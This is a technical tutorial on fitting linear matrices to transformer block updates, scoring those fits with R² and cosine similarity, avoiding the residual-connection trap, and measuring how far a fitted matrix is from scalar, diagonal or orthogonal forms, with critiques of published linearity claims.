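The inverse of $C_{XX}$ corrects for correlation between the input entries. The second entry of the update has a covariance of 2 with each input entry, but W gives the first input entry no weight in predicting it. Its covariance with the first input entry arises only because the two input entries tend to rise together.

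Some researchers, including Yom Din and colleagues and Shopkhoev and colleagues, leave out the constant b. The solution then has the same form, but with $E[YX^\top]$ and $E[XX^\top]$ in place of the covariances, and the prediction for a zero input has to be zero. In the example, this raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.33. Leaving out b makes the result easy to multiply with other matrices, and Shopkhoev and colleagues can merge theirs into the existing weights of a feed-forward network without adding parameters. For a norm-attention block there is good reason to include b, because LayerNorm's offset and the average of the vectors that tokens attend to both contribute a constant to every update. Including b adds only d numbers to the d² in the matrix.

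### Ridge regression

The formula for W requires an inverse, which doesn't exist if the inputs never vary in some direction. That happens whenever there are no more samples than dimensions. It also happens with any amount of text if the inputs come from LayerNorm, because subtracting the mean removes one direction from every vector.

The fit is less precise in directions where the inputs have small but nonzero variance. Let $u$ be a unit eigenvector of $C_{XX}$ with eigenvalue $s$, which is the variance of the inputs along $u$. Then $Wu = C_{YX}u/s$, so a small $s$ magnifies any chance error in $C_{YX}$. With $n$ independent samples and an unexplained variance of $\sigma^2$ in one entry of the update, the standard error of the corresponding entry of $Wu$ is about $\sqrt{\sigma^2/(ns)}$. For 10,000 samples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, this is 0.01 in a direction with variance 1, but 0.32 in a direction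 with variance 0.001.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries, λ times the sum of the squared entries of W. The solution becomes

$$W_\lambda = C_{YX}\,(C_{XX} + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

which always exists for λ above zero. In the direction u, the penalty multiplies the earlier coefficient by s/(s + λ). With λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.99 where the variance is 1 and 0.09 where it is 0.001. The fit barely changes in well-sampled directions and shrinks towards zero in poorly sampled ones. The cost is that it also shrinks real effects there, so the matrix will underestimate the update for a text that happens to use those directions heavily.

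With ridge regression, the update is a safer target than the sum of input and update. Ridge shrinks the fitted map towards zero in poorly sampled directions, which erases those directions from the residual stream if the map predicts the sum but leaves them as they were if it predicts the update.

With enough data, the ridge penalty may have little effect. Shopkhoev and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 10,000 when fitting their replacement for whole layers, with errors summed over tokens rather than averaged. Benchmark accuracy stayed between 62.4% and 62.6%. Perplexity improved slightly, from 21.2 to 20.8, at a penalty of 1,000 but worsened to 22.9 at 10,000.

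### Overfitting

A matrix with millions of entries can appear to predict a target that is pure noise. The values of one update entry across n training tokens form a vector with n components, and so do the values of each of the d input entries. Least squares projects the update vector, which is the target, onto the space that the d input vectors span. If the target is random, about d/n of its squared length lies in that space by chance, so the fit has an R² of about d/n on its training data. For d = 4,096 and n = 8,192, this is about 0.5.

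On new tokens, the same matrix does worse than always predicting the average, because it adds noise. For independent Gaussian inputs, the expected R² on new data is about −d/(n − d − 1). The table applies both formulas to this example and to the sample sizes of two of the works above.

| Setting | d | n | R² on training data, pure noise | R² on new data, pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many tokens as dimensions | 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
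| Yom Din and colleagues, GPT-2 | 1,600 | 9,000 | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| Erdogan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 524,288 | 0.008 | −0.008 |

The same distortion affects a block that is partly predictable. If the best possible matrix has an R² of 0.6, a fit with n = 2d will score about 0.8 on the training data and 0.2 on new data. Only a score on held-out documents reveals the difference. Yom Din and colleagues scored their matrices on 3,000 separate sentences for this purpose. With half a million tokens, the formulas predict almost no gap, but they assume independent samples, and tokens from the same document are not independent. Held-out scores take little compute, so there is no reason to omit them.

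### A matrix from the weights alone

Multiplying the block's own weights together also gives a matrix, and requires no text. In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) did this for DINOv2, a vision transformer, which treats each patch of an image as a token. They wanted to explain why some patches end up with abnormally long vectors that point in nearly the same direction in every image.

They made two simplifications. They assumed that the input was a single token, which must give itself an attention weight of 1, so queries and keys drop out. They also ignored the division in LayerNorm. What remains is a product of fixed matrices: mean subtraction, gain, value matrix, output matrix and a final scaling specific to this model. For a language model with RMSNorm, the corresponding matrix is

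$$W_{\text{weights}} = \sum_h W^h_{VO}\,\Gamma = \sum_h M_h.$$

The feed-forward network has no such product, so Wang and colleagues fitted a matrix to its nonlinear part by least squares, using 100,000 random vectors as inputs.

The long patch vectors lay close to the direction that these matrices amplify most. With the attention block alone, the angle between them was below 40 degrees after layer 19, whereas two random directions would be almost perpendicular. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gave a direction even closer to the long patch vectors. The method worked even though every patch in a real image attends to many others.

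In a language model, the single-token assumption is exactly true for the first token. When Wang and colleagues extended the method to Llama 2 7B, the predicted direction was within 6.1 degrees of the long vectors at the layer that creates them, and within 2.9 degrees at the layer that shrinks them. Those predictions combine attention with the feed-forward network and cover only one direction per layer, which is much easier to predict than the update of every token.

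For later tokens, the product of weights can be far from the best linear prediction. For example, if a head always attends to the previous token and doubles its value, the true update is twice the previous token, but the product of weights predicts twice the current token. If each token is a single number with variance 1 and neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.3, this prediction has an R² of −0.4, which is worse than predicting the average. Least squares gives the best linear prediction from the current token, 0.6 times its value, but the R² is still only 0.09.

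$W_{\text{weights}}$ covers every direction, including those that no sampled text reaches, and has no sampling error. But it doesn't show how much a token attends to itself or what the surrounding tokens usually contain. A fitted matrix includes both effects but mixes them, so a large coefficient may mean that a token attends to itself, or only that its vector helps predict its neighbours. Comparing the two matrices can help distinguish these cases, because if the block mostly copies from the current token, the fit to normalised inputs should resemble $W_{\text{weights}}$.

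### The procedure in pseudocode

The covariances can be computed from running sums, so the activations don't have to be stored. For half a million tokens with 4,096 entries each, the inputs and updates of one layer would fill about 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, while each covariance matrix takes 67 megabytes. The sums should use 64-bit precision, because subtracting the averages at the end can cancel most of the leading digits. For n tokens with d entries each, the amount of computation grows in proportion to nd² + d³. Erdogan and colleagues needed less than 30 minutes on one A100 graphics processor for all 32 attention layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, including the time to run the text through it.

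```
split the documents into train, validation and test
n, sx, sy, Sxx, Syx = 0

for each document in train:
    X, Y = inputs and updates at the sampled positions   # one row per token
    n   += number of rows
    sx  += sum of rows of X;    sy  += sum of rows of Y
    Sxx += transpose(X) * X;    Syx += transpose(Y) * X

mx  = sx / n;                   my  = sy / n
Cxx = Sxx / n - outer(mx, mx);  Cyx = Syx / n - outer(my, mx)

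for each candidate lambda:
    solve W * (Cxx + lambda * I) = Cyx for W
    b = my - W * mx
    measure the squared error on validation

keep the W and b with the lowest validation error
report their error on test, once
```

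## Score the predictions with squared error and cosine similarity

In the four-token example used to illustrate least squares, each prediction differs from the true update by a vector of length 1. Three common scores for this fit are 0.83, 0.90 and 0.91, and they can differ far more on real activations.

### Squared error and R²

Let Y be a token's true update and Ŷ the prediction. The mean squared error is $E\,\lVert Y - \hat Y \rVert^2$, which is 1 in the example. It depends on scale: if a layer's updates and predictions were all twice as long, the error would be four times as large. To compare layers, we divide it by the variance of the updates:

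$$\text{relative squared error} = \frac{E\,\lVert Y - \hat Y \rVert^2}{E\,\lVert Y - E[Y] \rVert^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \text{relative squared error}.$$

Erdogan and colleagues call this ratio the normalised mean squared error. In the example it is 1/6, which gives the R² of 0.83 found earlier. Predicting the average update for every token gives an R² of 0, and a negative R² means the predictions are worse than that.

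Some researchers divide by the mean squared length of the updates, $E\,\lVert Y \rVert^2$, instead of the variance, and also call the result R². This can give a much higher score. Suppose the updates have a mean of length 10, and each differs from that mean by a vector of length 1. Always predicting the mean then gives a mean squared error of 1. The variance is also 1, so R² is 0 when we divide by the variance, but 0.99 when we divide by the mean squared length, which is 101. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) uses the mean squared length, so its scores could be high merely because a layer adds a similar vector to every token.

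### Pooled and averaged R²

The R² defined above is pooled, meaning that it adds up the errors of all entries before dividing. The alternative is to compute a separate $R^2_k$ for each entry k of the update and average the results, as Yom Din and colleagues do. If $v_k$ is the variance of entry k, then

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_k v_k R^2_k}{\sum_k v_k}, \qquad R^2_{\text{averaged}} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_k R^2_k.$$

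In the four-token example, the matrix predicts the first entry perfectly and the second with an R² of 0.8. The average R² is 0.90, but the pooled R² is 0.83 because the second entry has five times the variance of the first.

A few entries with very large variance can determine the pooled score. If one entry out of 100 has a variance of 10,000, the others have a variance of 1, and the matrix predicts only the large one, pooled R² is 0.99 and averaged R² is 0.01. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted matrices to the feed-forward networks of three small models and found something close to this in GPT-2. For the third network, pooled R² was 0.996, but the median R² over the 768 entries was only 0.16, and a matrix of rank 1 reached 90% of the pooled score. For the first network in Pythia 160M, pooled R² was 0.92 and the median was 0.89, and reaching 90% of the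 pooled score took a matrix of rank 376.

An entry that hardly varies can have an R² of −1,000 and pull the average R² across entries far down, which is a reason to report the median, as Whipp does. Both the average and the median depend on the coordinate system. Rotating all the update vectors and their predictions leaves pooled R² unchanged but mixes the entries together, so their separate scores change.

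Erdogan and colleagues choose which layers to replace using the sum of $1 - \rho_i^2$, where the canonical correlations $\rho_i$ are the correlations between the best-matched directions of input and output. This criterion gives equal weight to every direction and does not depend on the coordinates. It is an upper bound on the relative squared error, but a very loose one. With 4,096 directions and an average $\rho_i^2$ of 0.5, the sum is 2,048, although the relative squared error of a least-squares fit cannot exceed 1 on the data used for the fit. The sum is therefore useful for ranking layers but not for estimating the error.

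### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of a prediction is

$$\cos(Y, \hat Y) = \frac{Y \cdot \hat Y}{\lVert Y \rVert\, \lVert \hat Y \rVert},$$

usually averaged over tokens. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 indicates some relation.

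Cosine similarity ignores length. If the true update is (3, 4) and the prediction is (1.5, 2), the cosine is 1, but the squared error is 6.25, a quarter of the target's squared length. Length matters because the model adds the update to the residual stream. If the stream is (10, 0), adding (0, 2) turns it by 11.3 degrees, while adding (0, 1) turns it by 5.7 degrees. Later sub-modules normalise the sum, but that doesn't undo the difference in direction.

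If we rescale the prediction for a single token by the best possible factor, the remaining squared error is $1 - \cos^2$ times the target's squared length. Even a cosine of 0.9 leaves an error of 19% of that squared length, and a cosine of 0.65 leaves 58%.

A shared mean also inflates cosine similarity. If the mean has length 10 and the variation around it has length 1, predicting the mean for every token gives a cosine of about 0.995 and an R² of 0. Subtracting the average training update from both the target and the prediction before computing the cosine removes this inflation. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) defines a "linearity score" as the mean cosine between true and predicted outputs, without this subtraction. A component that adds nearly the same vector to every token could therefore score close to 1 even if the small differences between those vectors depend nonlinearly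 on the input.

Mean cosine also weights tokens differently from squared error. In the four-token example, all four errors have length 1, so squared error penalises them equally. The cosines range from 0.71 for the update (1, 1), predicted as (1, 0), to 0.997 for (1, 3), predicted as (1, 4), with a mean of 0.91. They differ because an error of a given length can change the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one. When errors grow in proportion to the length of the update, the longest updates dominate the squared error.

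Squared error and cosine similarity can therefore rank layers in opposite orders. Whipp reports an R² of 0.954 and a mean cosine of 0.650 for the second feed-forward network of GPT-2, and an R² of 0.736 and a mean cosine of 0.845 for the eleventh. If one output entry were large for every token, it would dominate the cosine too, so the low cosine in the second network suggests that a few tokens with very long output vectors account for most of the variance.

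A researcher can also fit the matrix by maximising cosine similarity instead of minimising squared error. No direct formula gives this matrix, so it has to be trained iteratively. When Shopkhoev and colleagues replaced a quarter of Llama 2 7B with a matrix, the model kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score with the cosine fit and 89.9% with least squares. To save memory, they maximise the cosine between the matrix's output and the change that the missing layers would have made. Doubling the matrix doesn't affect this cosine, so the objective leaves the length of the predicted change undetermined. They found that this simplification made a negligible difference in practice, but the lengths of the matrix's predictions still have to be checked separately.

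### The residual trap

All of these scores can be close to 1 for a completely unpredictable block if the target includes the residual connection. Let the stream vector x have length 1, and let the update Δ have length 0.1 and be perpendicular to x. The output x + Δ has length $\sqrt{1.01}$, so its cosine with the input is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.01}} \approx 0.995.$$

The identity matrix predicts that the output equals the input. Its squared error is 0.01, and the squared length of the output is 1.01. If the vectors average zero over the tokens, its R² is 0.99, even though it predicts nothing about the update.

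The table repeats the calculation for other update lengths. Its last column assumes a matrix that explains half of the update's variance.

| Length of update relative to stream | Cosine of input and output | R² of the identity for the output | R² for the output if a matrix explains half the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 0.917 | 0.959 |
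| 1 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

At a relative length of 0.1, the whole range from a useless matrix to a perfect one lies between 0.990 and 1. Since the least-squares fits for the update and the output leave the same errors, one score can be converted into the other:

$$1 - R^2_{\text{update}} = \big(1 - R^2_{\text{output}}\big)\, \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x + \Delta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)}.$$

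If the update is a tenth as long as the stream, an R² of 0.995 for the output corresponds to an R² of about 0.5 for the update. If the update is 0.3 times as long as the stream, its R² is about 0.94. Readers can learn little about the block from the published figure without the variances of the output and the update.

Updates are often small relative to the stream because the stream accumulates everything earlier layers added. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that before training, all sub-modules produce outputs of about the same expected length, so later ones change the longer stream less. Training could compensate with larger weights, but most training methods discourage them. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás et al. found that attention updates shrank sharply relative to the stream around the middle of the model.

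He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, use the cosine between a layer's input and output to find attention layers that a model can do without. Removing the eight attention layers with the highest cosines from Mistral 7B lowered its average score on eight benchmarks only from 70.3 to 69.8. But this cosine measures how little a layer changes the residual stream, not how linear the layer is. A block that doubled some entries and flipped the sign of others would be exactly linear and have a low cosine, while a highly nonlinear block that made tiny updates would have a high one. Erdogan and colleagues found their canonical-correlation criterion more reliable than cosine distance for choosing layers to replace with a matrix.

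### *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*

The best-known claim of near-linearity in language models involves this trap. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reported an almost perfect linear relationship between the vectors of successive layers in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, among others. It measured full layers, including the feed-forward network. The text came from English Wikipedia, according to the code's documentation.

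They put the vectors entering a layer into a matrix X and those leaving it into a matrix Y, with one row per token. They subtracted the average row from each matrix and divided each by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ for the results, the score is

$$1 - \min_{A \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times d}} \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert_F^2.$$

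They call it a generalised Procrustes similarity. The ordinary Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections, often combined with uniform stretching, but here A can be any d × d matrix. For example, if a layer doubles one of two uncorrelated entries with equal variance and leaves the other alone, the unrestricted score is 1, while the best rotation with uniform stretching scores 0.9.

The score equals pooled R². Rescaling X has no effect because A can undo it. Dividing Y by its norm sets the total variation to 1, so the minimum is the relative squared error of the best affine fit. The formula uses the same tokens for fitting and scoring, so overfitting can raise the score.

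The score was about 0.99 with the residual connection included. It fell significantly when Razzhigaev and colleagues scored only the update, which is each layer's output minus its input. They acknowledged that the high score was partly due to the small size of each layer's contribution, and warned that the linearity was less straightforward than it first appeared. The evidence that the layers' own computations are linear is therefore much weaker than the paper's title and the 0.99 figure imply. The public code includes both versions of the score. The function that scores the update has "centered" in its name, which here means that the input has been subtracted.

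They also found that the average score with the residual connection gradually fell during pretraining. After fine-tuning on specific tasks, the score without the residual connection rose in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.382. These are trends in different quantities, although Razzhigaev and colleagues present them as opposites. The score with the residual connection falls whenever updates grow relative to the stream, even if they remain equally predictable.

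The pruning experiments removed the layers with the highest scores one after another. Removing a few did little damage. Replacing each removed layer with a fitted matrix, trained further to imitate the original layer, raised perplexity less than removal alone. Small layer updates would explain why a few layers can be removed, so that result adds little evidence of linearity. The advantage of the trained matrices over removal is better evidence, although the extra training may explain part of that advantage.

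In the last set of experiments, they trained small models with the Mistral architecture, at 150 and 650 million parameters, on simple stories and textbook-like text. They added a penalty that pushed the cosine similarity between successive layers' vectors towards 1. With this penalty, the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for the larger model and from 41.1 to 42.8 for the smaller one. GPT-4's average grade for the larger model's stories rose from 5.4 to 6.1. They also tried a penalty on the squared distance between layers, but only on the smaller model, where the SuperGLUE average was 41.6 at one strength and 40.6 at another, compared with 41.1 without a penalty.

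The cosine penalty lowered the linearity scores even though it made successive vectors more alike. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the model compensates with more nonlinear processing. The penalty may instead remove predictable updates that the model can do without, leaving updates that are harder to predict. The researchers did not test either explanation.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

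Later research confirmed that successive states are very similar and clarified how much of this similarity follows from the architecture. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, consider an idealised stream in which every layer adds an update of equal variance, uncorrelated with the others. After 31 layers, the stream contains 31 equal shares of variance, and the next layer adds one more. The old stream would therefore explain 31/32 of the new stream's variance, an R² of 0.97, even if the new update were impossible to predict from it.

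States in real language models tend to be more similar across layers than those in the idealised stream. Gahtan and colleagues averaged the similarity between all pairs of layers and converted it into an "effective depth", which is 1 if all states are the same up to rotation and scale, and equals the number of layers if they are unrelated. The idealised stream has an effective depth just under 2, however many layers it has. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they tested were 20% to 44% below this. They traced most of the gap to correlations between different layers' updates and cautioned against concluding that the layers are unused. Their measure compares the geometry of states and doesn't test whether a matrix can predict an update.

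Salfati measured that more directly by fitting matrices to the updates of full layers. In Mistral 7B, R² ranged from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.93 in the last, rather than being 0.99 in every layer. In GPT-2, it was about 0.95 throughout. These figures may still be too high, because Salfati doesn't subtract the mean and scores each matrix on the same 8,192 tokens used to fit it.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine close to 1 between full updates and a token-wise approximation of them. The remaining errors often pointed more than 60 degrees away from the main direction. In four Pythia models, the size of the error correlated strongly with how much the model's output changed (rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.91), but in DistilGPT-2 the correlation was only 0.32. A high average cosine can therefore hide small errors that contain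 much of what matters for the prediction.

In their own follow-up, *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) kept the residual connection in the fit but measured the length of each token's error. This avoids part of the problem, since the error vector is the same with or without the residual connection. In 13 models, tokens with larger errors tended to carry less information about the preceding text, with correlations from 0.05 in Llama 3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma 2 9B. But a token with a short update can have a small error even if the layer is highly nonlinear. Dividing each error by the length of that token's update would help to separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of update length.

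### Baselines

A score is hard to interpret without the scores of simpler predictions on the same test tokens, so every report on a fit should include four such comparisons.

The **mean baseline** predicts the average training update for every token. Its R² will be about 0, but its cosine similarity can be high. In the four-token example, the mean has a cosine of 0.83, so the fitted matrix's 0.91 is a modest improvement.

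The **zero baseline** predicts no update. If the target is the output, this is the **identity baseline**, which predicts that the output equals the input. Yom Din and colleagues used the identity as their baseline for predicting later layers' vectors from earlier ones. Their fitted matrices had a higher R² throughout GPT-2 and BERT, and in BERT the identity failed between most pairs of layers. Zero is a very weak baseline for updates with a large mean. For example, if the mean update has length 10 and the updates have a variance of 1, the baseline's R² is −100. Its cosine similarity is undefined because a zero vector has no direction.

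**Shuffled pairs.** Match each training input with the update of a randomly chosen token, fit a new matrix, and score it on correctly matched test tokens. R² should be zero or slightly negative, and the cosine should be about the same as when predicting the mean update. A clearly positive R² indicates an error in the procedure. Shuffling only within each document breaks the link between a token and its own update but keeps properties such as topic and style, so R² then estimates how much of the fit depends on the document alone.

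A small nonlinear regressor, such as a neural network, can help explain the matrix's errors by predicting the update from the same single vector. If the regressor does much better than the matrix, the update depends nonlinearly on the token's own vector. If it does no better, the missing information may be in the other tokens, or the regressor may be too small or badly trained. Whipp used a regressor with twice as many parameters as the matrix. It raised R² only from 0.954 to 0.960 in the second feed-forward network of GPT-2, and from 0.40 to 0.48 in that of a 160-million-parameter LLaMA-style model. A feed-forward network's output depends entirely on the token's own vector, so a large enough regressor could in principle reach 1. The 0.48 therefore reflects the regressor's limits, and a low score for attention could too.

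Poor training can also lower a regressor's score. Whipp trained a plain matrix by gradient descent and got an R² of about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, whereas the exact least-squares solution scored 0.95. The trained matrix needed about 50,000 steps to match that score, because the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. A safer design is to keep the least-squares matrix fixed and train the network only on the matrix's errors, stopping when the validation score no longer improves.

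Small differences between scores may be due to the choice of text. When Whipp divided the text into five consecutive parts and tested on each in turn, the standard deviation of R² across the parts averaged 0.024 and reached 0.062. Retraining the nonlinear regressors from different random starting points usually changed R² by no more than 0.001, so the variation between training runs greatly understates the uncertainty.

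### Patterns of scores

| Pattern | Likely reading | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| R² near 1 for the output, near 0 for the update | The update is small and the matrix mostly copies its input | Compare with the identity |
| Cosine near 1, R² near 0 | The updates share a large mean | Subtract the mean and recompute the cosine |
| Cosine still near 1 after subtracting the mean, R² low | The directions are right but the lengths are wrong | Compare predicted and true lengths |
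| Pooled R² high, median R² over entries low | A few entries hold most of the variance | List the variance and R² of each entry |
| Pooled R² high, mean cosine low | A few tokens have very long updates | Score first tokens and other tokens separately |
| R² high on training documents, low on new ones | The matrix is overfitted, or the new text is different | Use more documents or a stronger ridge penalty |
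| R² low for the matrix, much higher for a nonlinear regressor | The update is a curved function of the token's own vector | Refit with normalised inputs |
| R² low for both | Other tokens determine the update, or the regressor is inadequate | Train a larger regressor, then add information about earlier tokens |

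## Measure how far the fitted matrix is from a scalar matrix

A high R² for the update means that one matrix predicts it well, but that matrix could do very different things. It could multiply every vector by 0.2, so that the block only makes each token's vector 20% longer, or it could amplify some directions, erase others and rotate the rest. The difference matters because normalisation removes scale. If the update is 0.2x, the stream becomes 1.2x, and the feed-forward network receives the same input as it would without the block. The only lasting effect is that later updates are smaller relative to the stream.

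To tell these cases apart, we can measure how far the matrix is from a scalar matrix, which is a number times the identity.

### The nearest scalar matrix

Let W be the fitted d × d matrix, ‖W‖ its Frobenius norm and tr(W) its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The squared distance from W to cI is

$$\lVert W - cI \rVert^2 = \lVert W \rVert^2 - 2c\,\mathrm{tr}(W) + c^2 d.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = tr(W)/d, the average diagonal entry. Substituting this value and dividing by ‖W‖ gives the relative scalar distance:

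$$\delta = \frac{\lVert W - cI \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(W)^2}{d\,\lVert W \rVert^2}}.$$

For the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1), the trace is 3 and the squared norm is 5, so c = 1.5 and δ = √(1 − 9/10) ≈ 0.316.

The distance δ is 0 for a scalar matrix and 1 for any matrix with zero trace. For a rotation of the plane by an angle θ, it is |sin θ|, so a 30-degree rotation gives 0.5. The matrix −I has a distance of 0 although it reverses every vector, so c should be reported along with δ.

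A large random matrix has a distance δ of almost exactly 1. If its entries are independent with mean zero, the scalar part's share of the squared norm is about 1/d², or 6 parts in 100 million for d = 4,096. In general this share is 1 − δ². A matrix with δ = 0.99 is far from scalar, but its diagonal is not random, because the scalar part's share is still 2%, over 300,000 times what chance would produce at this d.

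Rank also limits how small δ can be. For a d × d matrix of rank r, the scalar share is at most r/d. In a model with d = 4,096, a single head with 128-dimensional values has a value-output matrix of rank at most 128, so its δ is at least 0.984. Only the sum over many heads can come close to a scalar matrix.

Some evidence suggests that trained weights contain a scalar part. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, plotted the product of the value and output matrices in pretrained vision transformers and found a noticeably negative diagonal. They imitated this in new models by starting from random noise minus a multiple of the identity, in proportions that give δ ≈ 0.71. A small model trained this way classified 91.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.7% when they made the scalar part positive. The pattern was less clear in language models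 and often had the opposite sign. These results are for products of weights, however, and a fitted matrix also depends on the content of the surrounding tokens.

### The residual connection adds an identity matrix

Including the residual connection distorts δ much as it distorts prediction scores. With raw vectors as input, the matrix for the output is W + I. To see the effect, split W into cI + R, where R has a trace of zero, and let ρ = ‖R‖/√d. Then

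$$\delta = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{c^2 + \rho^2}}.$$

A random W with a Frobenius norm of 0.3√d has c ≈ 0 and ρ = 0.3, so δ is about 1. Adding the identity raises c to about 1 and leaves ρ unchanged, so δ falls to 0.3/√1.09 ≈ 0.29. The block now looks like a mild rescaling, even though W is entirely random.

Including the residual connection can also increase the distance. If W is −0.9I plus a remainder with ρ = 0.1, adding the block's output to its input cancels most of each vector. Without the residual connection, δ is 0.11. Including it changes c from −0.9 to 0.1 and raises δ to 0.71. Reporting c and ρ lets readers convert between the two versions.

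*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) studied task vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its internal state. It fitted a matrix that predicts how a task vector added at one layer changes the state at the last layer. This matrix approached the identity as the starting layer moved towards the end. Residual connections would produce this trend, since fewer updates remain to be added, so it gives little evidence about whether any single block is scalar. For early layers, the matrix's rotation was important. Applying it alone turned the task vectors towards the directions that represent the task's answers.

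### Normalisation gains change the coordinates

Fitting from the normalised vector $n_i$ introduces a different problem, because the learned gains scale each entry of $n_i$ differently relative to the residual stream. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1, and the block adds half of x/r(x) to the stream. This update only rescales each token's vector. But the matrix that produces it from $n_i$ has to undo the gains, so it is diag(1/4, 1/2), whose distance from a scalar matrix is 0.316.

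A few unusual gains are enough to cause a large error. In Llama 2 7B, Srivastava and Kanan found that about 99% of the gains change in nearly the same way from layer to layer, while about 1% deviate strongly and some stay near zero throughout. If 99% of a layer's gains were 1 and the rest were 0.1, the matrix for a pure rescaling would have a distance of 0.63.

The gains are also partly arbitrary because the weights that follow can absorb them, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Two models that compute the same function can therefore give different distances when the fit starts from $n_i$.

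Fitting from x/r(x), the normalised vector before the gain, solves this problem. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does the equivalent for LayerNorm by folding the gain and the mean subtraction into the weights.

### Directions with little data

The distance δ counts every direction equally, including those where the inputs hardly vary. Without a ridge penalty, chance errors in those directions inflate ‖W‖ and push δ towards 1. A ridge penalty can also raise δ, because it shrinks W. For example, suppose a block returns every input unchanged, and the inputs have almost no variance in half the directions. If the penalty sets W to zero in those directions, δ is 0.71, even though W leaves nearly every actual input unchanged.

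*Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) shows that LayerNorm outputs have no variance along the vector of inverse gains, (1/γ₁, …, 1/γ_d), provided no gain is zero. Changing how W acts on that direction leaves the predictions unchanged but can change δ. In nine LayerNorm models with random weights, the direction of least variance after the final normalisation matched this vector almost perfectly. Training produced more directions with very little variance. RMSNorm has no such built-in direction, but its outputs can still vary very little in some directions.

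A data-weighted distance solves this by comparing what W and cI do to actual inputs. Let $\tilde x$ be an input minus the average input. The c that minimises the mean squared difference between $W\tilde x$ and $c\tilde x$ is

$$c_{\text{data}} = \frac{E[\tilde x^\top W \tilde x]}{E[\tilde x^\top \tilde x]},$$

and the corresponding distance is

$$\delta_{\text{data}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\big(E[\tilde x^\top W \tilde x]\big)^2}{E[\tilde x^\top \tilde x]\; E\,\lVert W\tilde x \rVert^2}}.$$

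This distance equals δ when the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For W = diag(2, 1) with variances of 1 and 0.01, $c_{\text{data}}$ is 1.99 and δ is 0.316. The distance is only 0.05, because almost all the variation lies along the first entry, which W doubles. Computing the distance takes no further pass through the model, because the three averages are $\mathrm{tr}(WC_{XX})$, $\mathrm{tr}(C_{XX})$ and $\mathrm{tr}(WC_{XX}W^\top)$, and the fit has already produced $C_{XX}$.

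This version also has a simple relation to prediction scores. Suppose we predict the update with just c times the input plus a constant vector. For a least-squares fit without a ridge penalty, scored on its training data,

$$R^2_{\text{scalar}} = R^2_{\text{matrix}}\,\big(1 - \delta_{\text{data}}^2\big).$$

In the four-token least-squares example, the fitted matrix has an R² of 0.83 and $\delta_{\text{data}}$ is 0.63, so the best scalar prediction has an R² of 0.5. The matrix explains another third of the variance by treating directions differently. Adding the scalar prediction to the baselines gives the same information on held-out text.

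If one direction holds 95% of the variance and W only stretches it, the weighted distance $\delta_{\text{data}}$ will be small whatever W does to the other directions. In a fit to raw inputs, the extremely long vectors of first tokens can create such a dominant direction. It is therefore best to report both distances and to exclude first tokens when computing the weighted one.

### Distances from diagonal and orthogonal matrices

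A matrix that is far from scalar may still be simple. It could scale each entry separately, as a diagonal matrix does. Or it could rotate or reflect all vectors and stretch them equally, which makes it a scaled orthogonal matrix. The nearest diagonal matrix keeps the diagonal of W and sets everything else to zero. The nearest scaled orthogonal matrix comes from the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal. Its entries $\sigma_k$, the singular values, are the factors by which W stretches vectors along d perpendicular directions. Replacing each of them with their average gives the nearest scaled orthogonal matrix, so the relative distances are

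$$\delta_{\text{diag}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum_k W_{kk}^2}{\lVert W \rVert^2}}, \qquad \delta_{\text{orth}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\big(\sum_k \sigma_k\big)^2}{d \sum_k \sigma_k^2}}.$$

Every scalar matrix is both diagonal and scaled orthogonal, so neither distance can exceed δ.

| Matrix | Distance from scalar | Distance from diagonal | Distance from scaled orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
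| diag(1, −1), a reflection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four-token example | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Large random matrix | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

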